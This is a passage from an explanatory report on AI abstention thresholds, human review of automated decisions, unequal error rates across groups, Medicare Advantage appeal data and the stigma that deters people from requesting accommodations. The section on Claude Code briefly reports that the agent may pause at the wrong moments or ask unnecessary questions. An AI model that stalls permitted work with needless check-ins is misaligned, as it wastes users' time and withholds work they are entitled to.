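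The rule makes it worthwhile for a model to admit doubt, but the model still has to estimate p. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested whether training could teach a model to do this. They trained Qwen3-14B on trivia questions from TriviaQA with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and training favours the ones that score best. They used the same rule but multiplied every score by 1 − t, which doesn't change when the model should answer.

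Results varied too much between training runs to show a benefit from matching the penalty to the confidence the prompt asked for. One difficulty is that the training compares each try with the other tries at the same question. If the model never abstains in any of them, a higher t lowers all their scores by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't change and the model learns nothing from the penalty.

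Terven and colleagues left the original model unchanged and trained a separate selector to predict whether the model's answers were right. This worked better than a filter based on self-verification. With the selector, the system answered 30.9% of new TriviaQA questions instead of 20.2%, and the error rate on those answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%.

The benefit carried over only partly to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. The selector still beat the filter, but 43.0% of the answers it let through were wrong, and the system scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. In an earlier round of the project, three models trained with a penalty did better on both sets than versions trained without one, but all three still scored below zero on NQ-Open.

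Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had more success with transfer in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*. They trained small models to decide, before trying a question, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. For one model, reinforcement learning raised the F1 score of these choices on maths from 0.51 to 0.80 without making the model worse at maths. Training it to copy the correct choice instead left it with only 13% of its original problem-solving performance. The skill learned through reinforcement learning also carried over to other subjects and datasets they tried.

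The two findings are compatible. Yang and colleagues measured only how well a model sorted questions. Terven and colleagues set a harder test by also requiring answers to be right often enough to justify the penalty, which better sorting doesn't guarantee.

It is also doubtful that a model needs to learn to abstain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared models trained to abstain with the original models under an outside threshold, with both answering the same share of questions. Of the questions the trained models skipped, the original models would have got 84.3% wrong. The figure was 84.6% for questions skipped using a threshold on an agreement score, and 59.5% using one on plain token probabilities. Where the trained models did better than the agreement score, it was because they had become better at answering.

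The models' coverage also barely changed, even when Zhang and colleagues retrained them with different rewards for abstaining. An operator with six reviewers on Monday and two on Saturday would do better with a threshold set outside the model, because the operator can adjust it quickly.

### When Claude Code stops to ask

Most of this evidence comes from test questions with known answers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead examines real work, using 500,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. These sessions are the source of the earlier finding that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Claude also asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it.

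Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty. But it cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may cause some of the pauses. In 35% of stops, Claude was offering the user a choice between approaches, and in 12% it needed a password or other access, neither of which means it was about to make a mistake. Nobody counted the mistakes Claude made without stopping, so the share it caught is unknown. Claude also did the classifying, because privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from reading the sessions.

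Users interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. The user in these sessions is usually a programmer, who, like the recruiter using screening software, may not be the person affected by the result.

### Whom the errors fall on

A confidence threshold can make a system more accurate on average but less accurate for some of the people it judges. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* and explained it using the *margin*, which is the model's confidence in a decision, counted as positive if the decision is right and negative if it is wrong. Confident correct decisions are at one end of this scale, confident mistakes are at the other, and doubtful decisions of both kinds are in the middle. A threshold removes the middle,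 so accuracy on the remaining decisions depends on how many confident correct decisions there are relative to confident mistakes.

Here is an example with 1,000 people in two groups:

| | Larger group (900) | Smaller group (100) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, high confidence | 700 | 20 | 720 |
| Right, low confidence | 110 | 40 | 150 |
| Wrong, low confidence | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong, high confidence | 20 | 20 | 40 |
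| Accuracy if the model decides every case | 90% | 60% | 87% |
| Accuracy if it hands off low-confidence cases | 97% | 50% | 95% |

The threshold raises overall accuracy from 87% to 95% but lowers accuracy for the smaller group from 60% to 50%. It catches 70 of the 90 mistakes about the larger group but only 20 of the 40 about the smaller one.

This effect can be derived mathematically for a group whose margins form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². At confidence c, the model gives e^(2μc/σ²) right answers for every wrong one. When μ is positive, that ratio grows with confidence, so a higher threshold improves accuracy. When μ is negative, the model gets most of the group wrong, and its most confident answers are wrong most often. Jones and colleagues prove a more general result for symmetric curves. If the curve is lopsided, a higher threshold can reduce accuracy even for a group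 that the model mostly gets right, as it does for the smaller group in the table.

They found unequal effects in all five datasets they tested. In one, a model learned to identify hair colour in photographs partly from the person's gender. In the group where that shortcut misled it most, accuracy fell as the threshold rose. In another dataset, of sentence pairs, accuracy rose for every group, but least for the group where it started lowest. When the model answered only half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for that group and from 77% to 95% for the next lowest.

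A shortcut that usually works can make a model dangerously confident when it is wrong. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube on an X-ray instead of the fluid. It may then confidently clear a patient who has fluid but no tube. Jones and colleagues point out that these patients matter most, because they may still be undiagnosed and untreated.

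These accuracy figures cover only the cases the model keeps. If reviewers correct every mistake they receive, the smaller group in the table ends up with 20 wrong decisions out of 100, down from 40 without handoffs, and the larger group with 20 out of 900, down from 90. Both groups are better off, but the smaller group's error rate goes from four times the larger group's to nine times. The smaller group also waits more, since 60% of its cases go to a reviewer, compared with 20% of the larger group's. Rabanser's 2025 work on artificially lowered confidence showed that an operator could create such a difference on purpose.

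One remedy is to fix the model before setting a threshold. Jones and colleagues trained models to do well on the worst-served group, so that accuracy was similar across groups when the models answered everything. Abstaining then improved accuracy for every group. This method requires knowing which group each training example belongs to.

Another is to promise each group its own maximum error rate, by running the procedure that Dong and Shinnou described in 2026 separately for each group. Groups with fewer set-aside cases then need a larger safety margin. Suppose an operator has 900 set-aside cases from one group and 100 from another, compares 10 thresholds, and wants both promises to hold with 95% probability. The safety margin is about 5.8 percentage points for the larger group and 17.3 for the smaller. If the model gets 3% of each group's cases wrong, the lowest maximum error rate the operator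 can promise the smaller group is about 20%. The operator would need 900 cases from that group to match the larger group's margin.

The operator also has to know who belongs to which group when it makes a decision. It may have everyone's age on record, but it is less likely to know who has a disability.

### Confident errors when conditions change

An operator chooses a threshold using past cases, and the model may behave differently on new ones. Terven and colleagues compared their selector with a filter calibrated on TriviaQA, which was set to release an answer only if its estimated chance of being right was above 65%. On new TriviaQA questions, the filter released 40.2% of the answers, and 23.0% of those were wrong. On NQ-Open, a different dataset, it released 106 answers to 500 questions, and 67 of them (63%) were wrong.

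Strict grading exaggerates that figure, because it marks a right answer wrong if the wording isn't on the list of accepted answers. In a partial human check, 19 of 75 NQ-Open responses were right even though the automatic grader had marked them wrong. But the filter would still be far from 65%.

The filter did respond to the change, releasing about half as many answers as before. Its scores also still partly separated right answers from wrong ones, though AUROC fell from 0.779 to 0.648. When scores retain some of this separation, an operator can recover by collecting correct answers for some of the new cases and setting a new threshold.

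Raising the threshold without new data is a cruder fix. On NQ-Open, raising the selector's threshold from 65% to 85% cut its error rate from 45.7% to 33.8%. This was still more than twice the 15% a reader would expect from an 85% threshold, and the system answered only 4.3% of the questions.

A confidence threshold can't separate new mistakes from right answers when both score equally high. Suppose a legislature raises the income limit for a benefit from 1,000 to 1,200 a month, and a model trained on old decisions refuses a family that earns 1,150. The refusal would have been clearly right under the old limit, so the model gives it a high score. Asking the model ten times would probably produce ten refusals. A threshold high enough to catch this case would also hand off most of the refusals that are still correct.

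The operator does know that the law has changed, and can respond with a rule that sends every refusal between 1,000 and 1,200 to a person. Other changes are unannounced, such as a new pay-slip format that the model misreads. The scores may not reveal these changes, but the random checks described earlier would show errors rising among the cases not sent to a person.

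## How often people use a right to human review

An affected person may know that a decision is wrong when the model's score gives no sign of it, but a reviewer can help only if she asks. Measuring how often people ask requires knowing how many asked and how many could have. US health insurers have to report both numbers for one large programme. The insurer already holds the patient's medical details, so an appeal rarely requires her to reveal a stigmatised condition for the first time.

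### Appeals against refused treatment

Medicare Advantage is the version of Medicare that private insurers run, and it covers about 33 million people. Almost all members need the insurer's approval, called prior authorisation, before it will pay for some kinds of care, such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. If the insurer refuses, the patient or the clinician can appeal.

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, tracks a year of requests through this process using data that insurers must send to the government.

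| Stage in 2024 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | |
| Refused in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% of requests |
| Appealed | About 470,000 | 11.5% of refusals |
| Overturned in full or in part | About 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals |

The review load was small, at fewer than one appeal for every 100 requests. People appealed a larger share of refusals than in 2019, when they appealed 7.5%. The share was also far higher than in the figures behind California's SB 1120, which show that customers challenged fewer than 0.2% of denied claims in 2021. The gap between the two may be partly because claims usually arrive after treatment, whereas a refused authorisation can prevent it.

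The figures are an imperfect guide to how people respond to AI. Insurers use AI to review some requests, but KFF's data don't separate those from requests that staff decided. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they approve or deny with AI.

The figures also don't separate patients' appeals from clinicians'. A doctor's office has staff who know the forms and a financial interest in the treatment going ahead. A family that loses its food card has no such help, so 11.5% may overestimate how many people would appeal on their own. Since nobody appeals an approval, a right to appeal also can't catch the insurer's mistaken approvals.

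### Why the 2025 success rate is lower

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports a 67% success rate for Medicare Advantage appeals in 2025. KFF had to calculate this figure differently from the earlier 80.7%, so the gap between them may not reflect a real fall.

The 2024 figure pools all the appeals that insurers reported to the government. For 2025, KFF collected percentages that six large insurers, covering 69% of members, posted on their websites. The appeal percentages exclude urgent requests and prescription drugs. Insurers didn't have to post the number of appeals behind each percentage, so KFF weighted them by how many members each insurer had.

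Weighting by membership can change the overturn rate a lot. Suppose two insurers have a million members each. One receives 1,000 appeals and overturns 900 refusals, and the other receives 100 and overturns 40. Pooling the appeals gives an overturn rate of 85% (940 of 1,100), while weighting by membership gives 65%, the average of the insurers' 90% and 40% rates.

Kaiser resembles the second insurer. In 2024 it had the lowest appeal rate, 1.6%, and the lowest success rate, 51.0%, so its few appeals barely affected the pooled figure. The 2025 figure instead weights Kaiser by its membership. The change in weighting can't explain the whole difference, because Kaiser's success rate also fell, to 40% in 2025. Without the number of appeals, we can't tell how much of the overall fall is real, or what share of refusals people appealed in 2025.

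### The refusals that nobody appealed

The 80.7% success rate covers only the refusals that patients and doctors chose to appeal, and they may have chosen the ones they expected to overturn. We therefore can't conclude from it that insurers get four refusals in five wrong, or estimate how many of the other 3.6 million refusals an appeal would have overturned.

Here are the results under two different assumptions about those 3.6 million:

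| | If 80.7% would have been overturned | If 10% would have been overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals overturned on appeal | 380,000 | 380,000 |
| Refusals nobody appealed that would have been overturned | 2,930,000 | 360,000 |
| Share of all such refusals that appeals caught | 11.5% | 51% |

Both assumptions fit the published figures, but the first implies eight times as many missed cases. Only checking a random sample of all refusals can show which assumption is more accurate.

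For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the US health department's Office of Inspector General reviewed 247 refusals that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. When a case depended on medical need, a refusal counted as a mistake only if a panel of three doctors agreed that the patient needed the treatment. The office estimated that 13.3% of refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%), far below four in five.

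Across the 15 insurers, this comes to 1,631 of the week's 12,273 refusals. The insurers had reversed an estimated 343 of these within three months, mostly after appeals, so appeals had a catch rate of at most about 21%. The other 1,288 made up about 11% of the refusals that still stood, close to the second assumption in the table.

The catch rate also suggests that people with good cases appeal more often. Across Medicare Advantage, people appealed 7.5% of refusals in 2019. If they had appealed at random, they would have caught about 7.5% of the mistakes, but appeals may have caught nearly three times as many. The estimate is rough, because the sample contained few reversals and some of those happened without an appeal.

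In the sample, whenever somebody appealed a refusal that the reviewers considered mistaken, the insurer reversed it. In one case, the insurer approved a scan for an 81-year-old with cancer of the womb lining, but five weeks late. In another case, the insurer refused a $150 scan for a 64-year-old with chest pain and shortness of breath because the patient hadn't had an X-ray first. The doctors on the panel thought the scan necessary to rule out a life-threatening aneurysm, but the refusal still stood three months later.

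The Inspector General's office couldn't say whether regulators would have treated all these refusals as improper, because official guidance was unclear about when insurers could add their own criteria. The sample is also better evidence about human decisions than about software, because insurers' clinical staff reviewed the requests.

The catch rate in the table's second column is 51%, well above 21%, partly because it counts every overturned refusal as a mistake. KFF points out that some of the original requests may have lacked required documents. An insurer can be right to refuse such a request and still approve it once the appeal supplies the missing documents.

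The 2019 figures suggest that appeals often succeed even when the original refusal was defensible. More than eight in ten appeals succeeded that year, overturning at least 6% of all refusals. But the Inspector General's office estimated that in only 2.8% of refusals had the request met the coverage rules and the refusal been reversed within three months. Some of the gap may come from later reversals or from insurers outside the sample. The rest would be successful appeals against defensible refusals.

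The success rate also depends on who hears the appeal and what happens next. In 2025 it was 47% in Medicaid plans run by private insurers and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two types of plan. The Inspector General, cited by KFF, suggested that this may lead Medicare Advantage insurers to look more closely at the first appeal. If so, part of the difference in success rates comes from the appeals process, not the quality of the original decisions.

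### Why some insurers get more appeals

Appeal rates vary widely between insurers. In 2024, they ranged from 1.6% of refusals at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. An earlier set of KFF figures contains a more extreme case. Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage + prior authorizations* reports that patients and clinicians appealed 50.4% of Cigna's refusals in 2022, when the average was 10%. If personal reluctance were the main reason people don't appeal, rates should be similar across insurers unless their members were very different, and it is hard to believe that Cigna's members were five times as assertive as average.

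Differences in process are a more likely explanation. One insurer might let a doctor appeal in a few clicks while another requires a letter and new records. Some insurers might also settle disputes by phone that others would handle as formal appeals. KFF's data don't show which of these differences matters most. Insurers also differ in which treatments they check and how ill their members are.

A low appeal rate doesn't always mean the process is bad. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and contracts with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may be able to resolve a disagreement before it becomes a formal refusal. If they do, the remaining refusals would be harder to overturn, which would fit the low success rate of appeals at Kaiser.

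Rates also vary by type of care. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, people appealed 6.4% of refused authorisations in the 2022 fiscal year, and 28.7% of those appeals succeeded. KFF breaks these figures down:

| Type of care | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% |
| Certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% |
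| Certain medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% |

The ambulance programme covers repeated, scheduled journeys, so a single refusal can cost an ambulance company many fares. That may be why these refusals attract so many appeals. Almost nobody appealed refusals of equipment such as power wheelchairs, even though nearly two-thirds of those appeals succeeded. An operator that used the number of appeals to decide where to look for mistakes would start with ambulances and might overlook the equipment.

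### Not knowing and not managing to ask

Some people don't ask for human review because they don't know they can. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses face matching at hundreds of airports, and travellers may decline it just by asking. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harms from AI, surveyed travellers about the system and found that 74% of them didn't know they could opt out, according to Marketplace's *Travelers aren't big fans of TSA's facial recognition program, report finds* (2025).

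Officers seem to have done little to tell travellers that they could decline. The Algorithmic Justice League says hundreds of travellers completed the survey, covering 91 airports, and 99% of them hadn't heard this from an officer. Some who tried to opt out faced hostility. People with a bad experience may have been more likely to respond, and these figures measure what travellers knew rather than how many opted out.

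Others know about a right but don't use it. In the survey of social media users mentioned earlier, 230 had appealed a platform's decision about their content. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) reports that another 245 had chosen not to, some because they didn't know how and others because they expected no reply.

Of those 475 users, 48% appealed, about four times the rate in Medicare Advantage. But the figure is self-reported, and users with a grievance may be more willing to answer questions about moderation. Platforms use software and human moderators, so not all these appeals were against automated decisions.

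Surveys can record the reasons people give for not asking, but not how many would have asked if they had known more or had help. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, tested the effect of information and help in an experiment on SNAP, the US food-aid programme. They studied 31,888 people in Pennsylvania aged 60 or over who received Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, but not SNAP. Most were probably eligible for both.

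Finkelstein and Notowidigdo divided these people at random into three equal groups. The first group got nothing. The second got a letter from the state saying they probably qualified, with a number to call, and most of those who didn't call got a reminder postcard eight weeks later. The third got nearly the same letter and postcard, but the number on theirs was for a non-profit whose staff filled in the application, helped collect documents and dealt with follow-up questions. Staff spent an average of 47 minutes on the phone with each caller who went on to apply.

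| | No letter | Letter only | Letter and help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the number | | 29% | 30% |
| Applied, among those who called | | 31% | 60% |
| Applied, among everyone | 7.7% | 14.7% | 23.8% |
| Enrolled within nine months | 5.8% | 10.5% | 17.6% |

(The letter-only column leaves out people who got a different version of the letter or no postcard.)

The letter alone raised enrolment by 4.7 percentage points, and help added another 7.1. Almost the same share of people called in both groups, so the promise of help didn't attract more callers. The difference came afterwards, when callers had to complete the application. Many people who knew about the benefit and called still didn't apply without help.

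Forgetting also reduced enrolment. The letter-only treatment raised enrolment to 11.2% with the postcard, which cost about 35 cents, but to only 9.2% without it. The total cost for each additional person enrolled was about $20 for the letter alone and about $60 for the letter with help.

Appealing against a decision can involve similar steps to applying for food aid, including a notice, a phone number, a form and a search for documents. The two still differ, and many of these people had never sought the benefit, let alone lost it. Colorado's notice of the right to review is like the letter sent without help.

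Finkelstein and Notowidigdo compare their results with two earlier experiments, which suggest that telling people about a benefit works best when they have little left to do to claim it. Telling low-income people who already filed tax returns that they probably qualified for a tax credit raised claims by 22 percentage points. Telling low-income school leavers about financial aid for college had no detectable effect on enrolment, but also helping them apply for the aid raised enrolment by 8 percentage points.

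Making it easier to ask could bring in more weak claims, as in the earlier food card example. In Pennsylvania, the share of people who applied tripled with help, but weak claims hardly became more common, and the state rejected about a quarter of applications in every group. But the researchers had chosen people likely to qualify. An offer to everyone a system refuses would reach many more people with weak cases.

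The extra applicants were less needy, though. SNAP pays more to households with less income, and the average monthly benefit was $146 for people who enrolled without a letter, $115 for those sent only a letter and $101 for those offered help. People who enrolled because of the letter or the help were also healthier on average than those who enrolled without either.

About 70% of the people sent a letter never called, although the post office returned fewer than 1% of the letters. On average, they looked needier than the people who called. Some may not have opened the letter, and others may have believed, perhaps rightly, that they didn't qualify. The offer of help made no difference to them because they had to call to get it.

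## Exceptions that require people to disclose something about themselves

Unlike a patient appealing to her insurer, a job applicant who has to mention her stammer to get a human interviewer may be revealing it for the first time, and to the company deciding whether to hire her. The ACLU (2026), a US civil liberties group, points out that federal and California law forbid employers from asking about disabilities before making a conditional job offer. An exception for people who stammer therefore works only if applicants choose to disclose their stammer.

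### When it pays to ask

Let p be the applicant's estimate of the chance that the company will grant her request, and B what the exception is worth to her. Asking takes effort, e. Revealing the condition has a stigma cost, s, which covers both her own shame and the way other people treat her. She also sees a chance r that somebody will penalise her later, at a loss of L. Asking is worthwhile only if

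p × B > e + s + r × L.

Suppose the exception is worth 100 to her and she thinks she has an 80% chance of getting it, so the expected benefit of asking is 80. Against that, the effort counts for 5, the stigma for 15, and what she sees as a 10% chance of a penalty of 500 for another 50. These add up to 70, so she asks. If the stigma counts for 30 instead, the total is 85 and she doesn't ask. The company could change her mind by promising to grant every request, which would raise the expected benefit to 100. But a company that already grants nearly every request has little to gain from that promise, and has to reduce the effort, the stigma, or the expected penalty instead.

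In hiring, the people who grant an applicant a human interview can also penalize her for what she disclosed to get it. If a human interviewer would raise her chance of getting the job by 10 percentage points, but the disclosure would lower it by 12, she should say nothing, even if asking takes no effort and the company never refuses.

### Doctors who needed help and didn't ask

Moreland, Pereira-Lima and colleagues (2026), in *Disability Accommodation Access and Requests in US Internal Medicine Residents With Disabilities*, studied this choice among hospital doctors in training. They used an optional survey, given after a national exam in August 2023, that asked residents whether they had a disability, whether their training programme had provided accommodations (adjustments such as a schedule that allows for medical appointments), and if not, why not.

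| Residents | Number |
|---|---|
| Completed the survey | 19,205 |
| Reported a type of disability | 1,824 |
| Gave information about accommodations | 1,052 |
| Needed accommodations and gave a clear answer about asking | 699 |
| Asked | 499 |
| Asked and received them | 482 |
| Asked and got a refusal | 10 |
| Asked and were still waiting | 7 |
| Didn't ask | 200 |

Among residents who needed accommodations, 28.6% didn't ask for them, while 96.6% of those who asked received them. Refusals therefore explain very little of the unmet need. Approving the 10 refused requests would have raised the share of these residents who had the accommodations they needed only from 69% to 70%. If the 200 who didn't ask had done so with the same success rate, the share would have risen to about 97%. This estimate may be too high, because residents who expected a refusal, perhaps rightly, had less reason to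 ask.

Of the 200 who didn't ask, 164 (82%) cited fear of stigma or bias, and 60 (30%) said their institution had no clear process. They could choose more than one reason.

The 82% partly reflects the method. Moreland and colleagues had no separate record of who had asked, so they counted a resident as not having asked if the resident ticked fear of stigma, missing documentation or an unclear process as a reason for going without. Someone too busy to ask would be counted only if they wrote that in under "other". With so few reasons listed, fear of stigma was likely to account for a large share.

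The missing answers matter more, because 772 of the 1,824 residents with a disability (42%) gave no usable information about accommodations. If all 772 needed accommodations, the share of residents needing them who didn't ask would be 14% if all 772 had asked and 66% if none had, compared with the reported 28.6%. Moreland and colleagues suspect that some residents feared their programme could trace their answers, although the survey had promised not to share them.

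*Disability prevalence, disclosure, and accommodation use in pediatric residency* (Boyd, Rule and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern, but in a tiny sample. Of 13 trainee paediatricians who needed accommodations, 8 received them, 3 didn't ask because they feared stigma, 1 lacked documentation and 1 was refused.

In the larger study, residents with cognitive disabilities, mostly attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), were much less likely to ask for help when they needed it. After adjusting for other differences, Moreland and colleagues found that their odds of asking were 0.16 times those of residents without such disabilities. For example, if 90% of residents without a cognitive disability asked (odds of 9 to 1), about 59% of those with one would ask (odds of 1.44 to 1). Women's odds of asking were 0.37 times men's, and Asian residents' odds were half those of white residents.

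### Conditions that other people can't see

A wheelchair user who asks for a ramp reveals nothing new, but someone with ADHD who asks for a quiet room may be telling her manager about the condition for the first time, and may also have to convince the manager that it is real.

Christ, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *Disability level and visibility*, looked for this difference among 409 US adults who'd had a disability at school. After controlling for severity and demographics, they found that people with less visible disabilities had more unmet needs at school and less positive attitudes towards asking for accommodations. But before those controls, visibility and unmet need were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.01). More visible disabilities tended to be more severe, and people with severe disabilities had more unmet needs, so the two effects may have cancelled out. The finding therefore depends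 on a good measure of severity, but the survey measured severity in adulthood, not at school.

People without a hidden condition may misjudge how willing they would be to reveal one. Sizemore, Von der Mehden and Schussler (2025), in *Undergraduate students with and without mental health concerns have different perceptions*, asked 803 biology students at a US university to imagine that a mental health concern was affecting their coursework and to say whether they would tell their instructor.

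| Answer | Students with a mental health concern | Students without one |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 9% | 25% |
| It would depend | 56% | 57% |
| No | 35% | 18% |

An employer that tested a disclosure form on staff who don't have the condition could greatly overestimate how many people would use it.

Stigma was not the students' only reason for staying silent. Among those who would say nothing, students with a concern were more likely than students without one to think that the instructor wouldn't care or believe them (21% vs. 11%) or wouldn't help (17% vs. 7%). In the model, those beliefs lower p. An organisation that grants nearly every request could easily correct them by publishing its approval rate, since people who expect a refusal can't otherwise know that refusals are rare.

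People may also disclose only part of a problem. The Institute for Work & Health's *Nearly half of workers with disabilities hide impact of health condition* (August 2026) reported on 695 Canadian workers whose health limited what they could do at work. Some 58% had told a supervisor about their limitations, but 21% of all the workers had told a supervisor and still hid difficulties from people at work. A worker might mention her migraines without saying how often she can't read a screen, and her supervisor may then make too small an adjustment.

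About a quarter of the workers who disclosed a condition received support. This figure isn't comparable to the 97% success rate among residents, because a worker can tell a supervisor about a condition without asking for anything.

People seem more reluctant to disclose a disability before they have the job. Signal49's *Supporting Employees with Disabilities*, based on a survey of 1,000 Canadian adults, found that 71% of employed people with disabilities had told their current employer, but only 57% had told prospective employers when applying. Fear isn't always the reason people don't disclose, as almost half of those who chose not to thought it unnecessary for doing their job.

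Respondents to the same survey reported outright refusals (20.0%), stigma (23.2%) and retaliation (16.3%), which gives a rough idea of the risks of asking. In the earlier example, the exception is worth 100 and the effort counts as a loss of 5. At these refusal and retaliation rates, people would keep quiet if they expected the harm from retaliation to exceed about 460, even if there were no stigma. Losing a job could easily be more than four or five times as bad as going without a quiet room. The risk may be higher still for people who haven't asked, since those who expected the worst had the most reason to keep quiet.

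### Experiments on stigma

As with requests for information and help, estimating how many more people would ask if the stigma were lower requires experiments. Most of these experiments concern welfare benefits.

In *It's Not Your Fault*, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2022) tested whether kinder wording would lead more people to seek emergency help with rent. The city of Austin, Texas, emailed 54,544 residents. Half got plain information about the rent scheme, and the other half got the same information with a message that struggling to pay rent was nobody's fault and that the scheme was there for every eligible resident. In the second group, 2.7% clicked through to the application site, compared with 2.0% in the first. The city couldn't tell how many went on to apply.

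In Denver, Colorado, the researchers could follow people further. They divided 62,529 households that probably rented their homes into three groups.

| | No postcard | Plain postcard | Destigmatising postcard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested an application | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Submitted an application | 0.53% | 0.66% | 0.73% |

(The first row covers only the 25,229 households served by the largest of three non-profits, because the other two didn't track requests reliably.)

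The destigmatising postcard did better than the plain one in both rows, but neither difference was statistically significant. For submitted applications, the result is compatible with a change of between about -10% and +30%. With so few applicants, the experiment could easily miss a useful effect and could also make a useless message look promising.

Lasky-Fink and Linos then showed the two postcards to 622 people on low incomes in an online experiment. The destigmatising version reduced the shame they said they would feel by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. It didn't significantly change their fear of what others would think, or the share who said they would probably apply (75% compared with 72%). In another online test, people found the destigmatising version slightly less credible.

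Earlier experiments also had mixed results. Lasky-Fink and Linos describe one in which letters meant to reduce the stigma of a tax credit made no meaningful difference to claims, perhaps because that credit carries little stigma. In another, people were about 30% more likely to want information about a food benefit when it was called "benefit transfer" rather than "food stamps", but nobody knows whether more of them claimed it. Together, these results are fair evidence that wording affects interest, but weak evidence that it gets more people to complete a request.

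A private way to ask may also solve only part of the problem. Lasky-Fink, Linos and Wallace (2026), in *Stigma and the Social Safety Net*, distinguish the shame people feel about receiving a benefit from their fear of what others will think. They measured both in a survey, in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. Among people on low incomes, those with one standard deviation more shame were 18.8 percentage points less willing to apply. Fear of other people's judgement had a weaker link. If a welfare office lets people apply where no neighbour can see them, it reduces the fear of exposure but may leave the shame. (This is a correlation, and it concerns what people said they would do.)

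Opening a benefit to more people looks more promising. In the same survey, Social Security, which the US government pays without an income test, carried 0.31 to 0.74 standard deviations less stigma than benefits reserved for people on low incomes. Social Security differs from those benefits in other ways, but an experiment with 4,000 people also suggests that wider eligibility reduces stigma. Participants saw pairs of imaginary programmes that varied in ten respects and chose the more stigmatised one. Raising the income limit for a family of three from $10,000 to $58,000 made them 4 to 5 percentage points less likely to choose a programme as the more stigmatised.

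Simpler access had less consistent effects. When a programme was hard to claim, conservatives were 3.7 points less likely to say they would be ashamed to use it, while liberals were 3.2 points more likely to say so. Some people may see a long form as proof that the others who get the benefit deserve it.

### How wider use weakens the signal

Wide eligibility may reduce stigma partly because using a benefit then reveals less about the person. If a school gives free lunches only to poor children, anyone who sees a child collect one learns that the family is poor. They can't learn this from a lunch that every child gets. Extra time in exams can also reveal who receives it. Nieminen (2022), in *Unveiling ableism and disablism in assessment*, cites repeated reports of exams where everyone leaves the hall except the students with extra time.

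Bayes' rule shows how much an exception reveals. Let q be the share of applicants who have a condition, a the share of them who use the exception, and b the share of everyone else who uses it. The chance that a user has the condition is

q × a / (q × a + (1 − q) × b).

Suppose that 5% of 1,000 applicants stammer and all of them choose a human interviewer.

| Share of other applicants who choose a human | People who choose a human | Chance that one of them stammers |
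|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 100% |
| 5% | 98 | 51% |
| 30% | 335 | 15% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 5% |

The first few applicants who choose a human but don't stammer do the most to hide those who do. Once 5% of the other applicants choose a human, a hiring manager who guesses that someone who made that choice stammers will be wrong about half the time. At 30%, the guess will be wrong 85% of the time, although that person is still three times as likely to stammer as the average applicant.

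To hide the reason this well, the company needs 335 human interviews instead of 50. It could get much of the protection with fewer interviews by giving a human interviewer to 5% of the other applicants, chosen at random. A manager who saw only that an applicant had a human interviewer couldn't tell whether the applicant had asked for one. The randomly assigned interviews could also serve as the random checks described earlier.

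This protection disappears if the form requires a reason. An applicant who has to tick "speech condition" reveals that condition to whoever reads the form, even if many others choose a human for other reasons.

### A deaf applicant's video interview

The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), against the software company Intuit and the video interview software company HireVue, shows how disclosure can fail even when an employer already knows about a disability. It concerns D.K., a Deaf Indigenous woman who had worked for Intuit over several tax seasons and earned a bonus every year. In spring 2024 she applied for promotion to seasonal manager, and Intuit asked her to record answers to timed questions on HireVue's platform.

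According to the complaint, the invitation gave a contact for technical support but no information about accommodations. D.K. knew how to request an accommodation only because she already worked there. She asked for a human captioner because parts of the interview had sound without subtitles, but the complaint says Intuit didn't provide one. New England Biz Law Update (2025) adds that, according to the complaint, Intuit told her HireVue's software had subtitles, and she ended up relying on her browser's automatic captions. Intuit turned her down for the job, and she received feedback to "practice active listening".

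The complaint also alleges that HireVue's software transcribes and scores applicants' speech, and that such systems handle deaf accents badly. It cites research in which several speech recognition systems got an average of half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. If software scores a faulty transcript, the errors may not lower its confidence, because a garbled answer can look like a clearly bad one.

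Both companies reject the complaint. HireVue's chief executive told HR Dive that it rests on the mistaken assumption that Intuit used HireVue's AI-based assessment. Intuit said the allegations were entirely without merit and that it gives reasonable accommodations to all candidates. If HireVue is right, that settles the dispute over AI scoring but not the one over captions.

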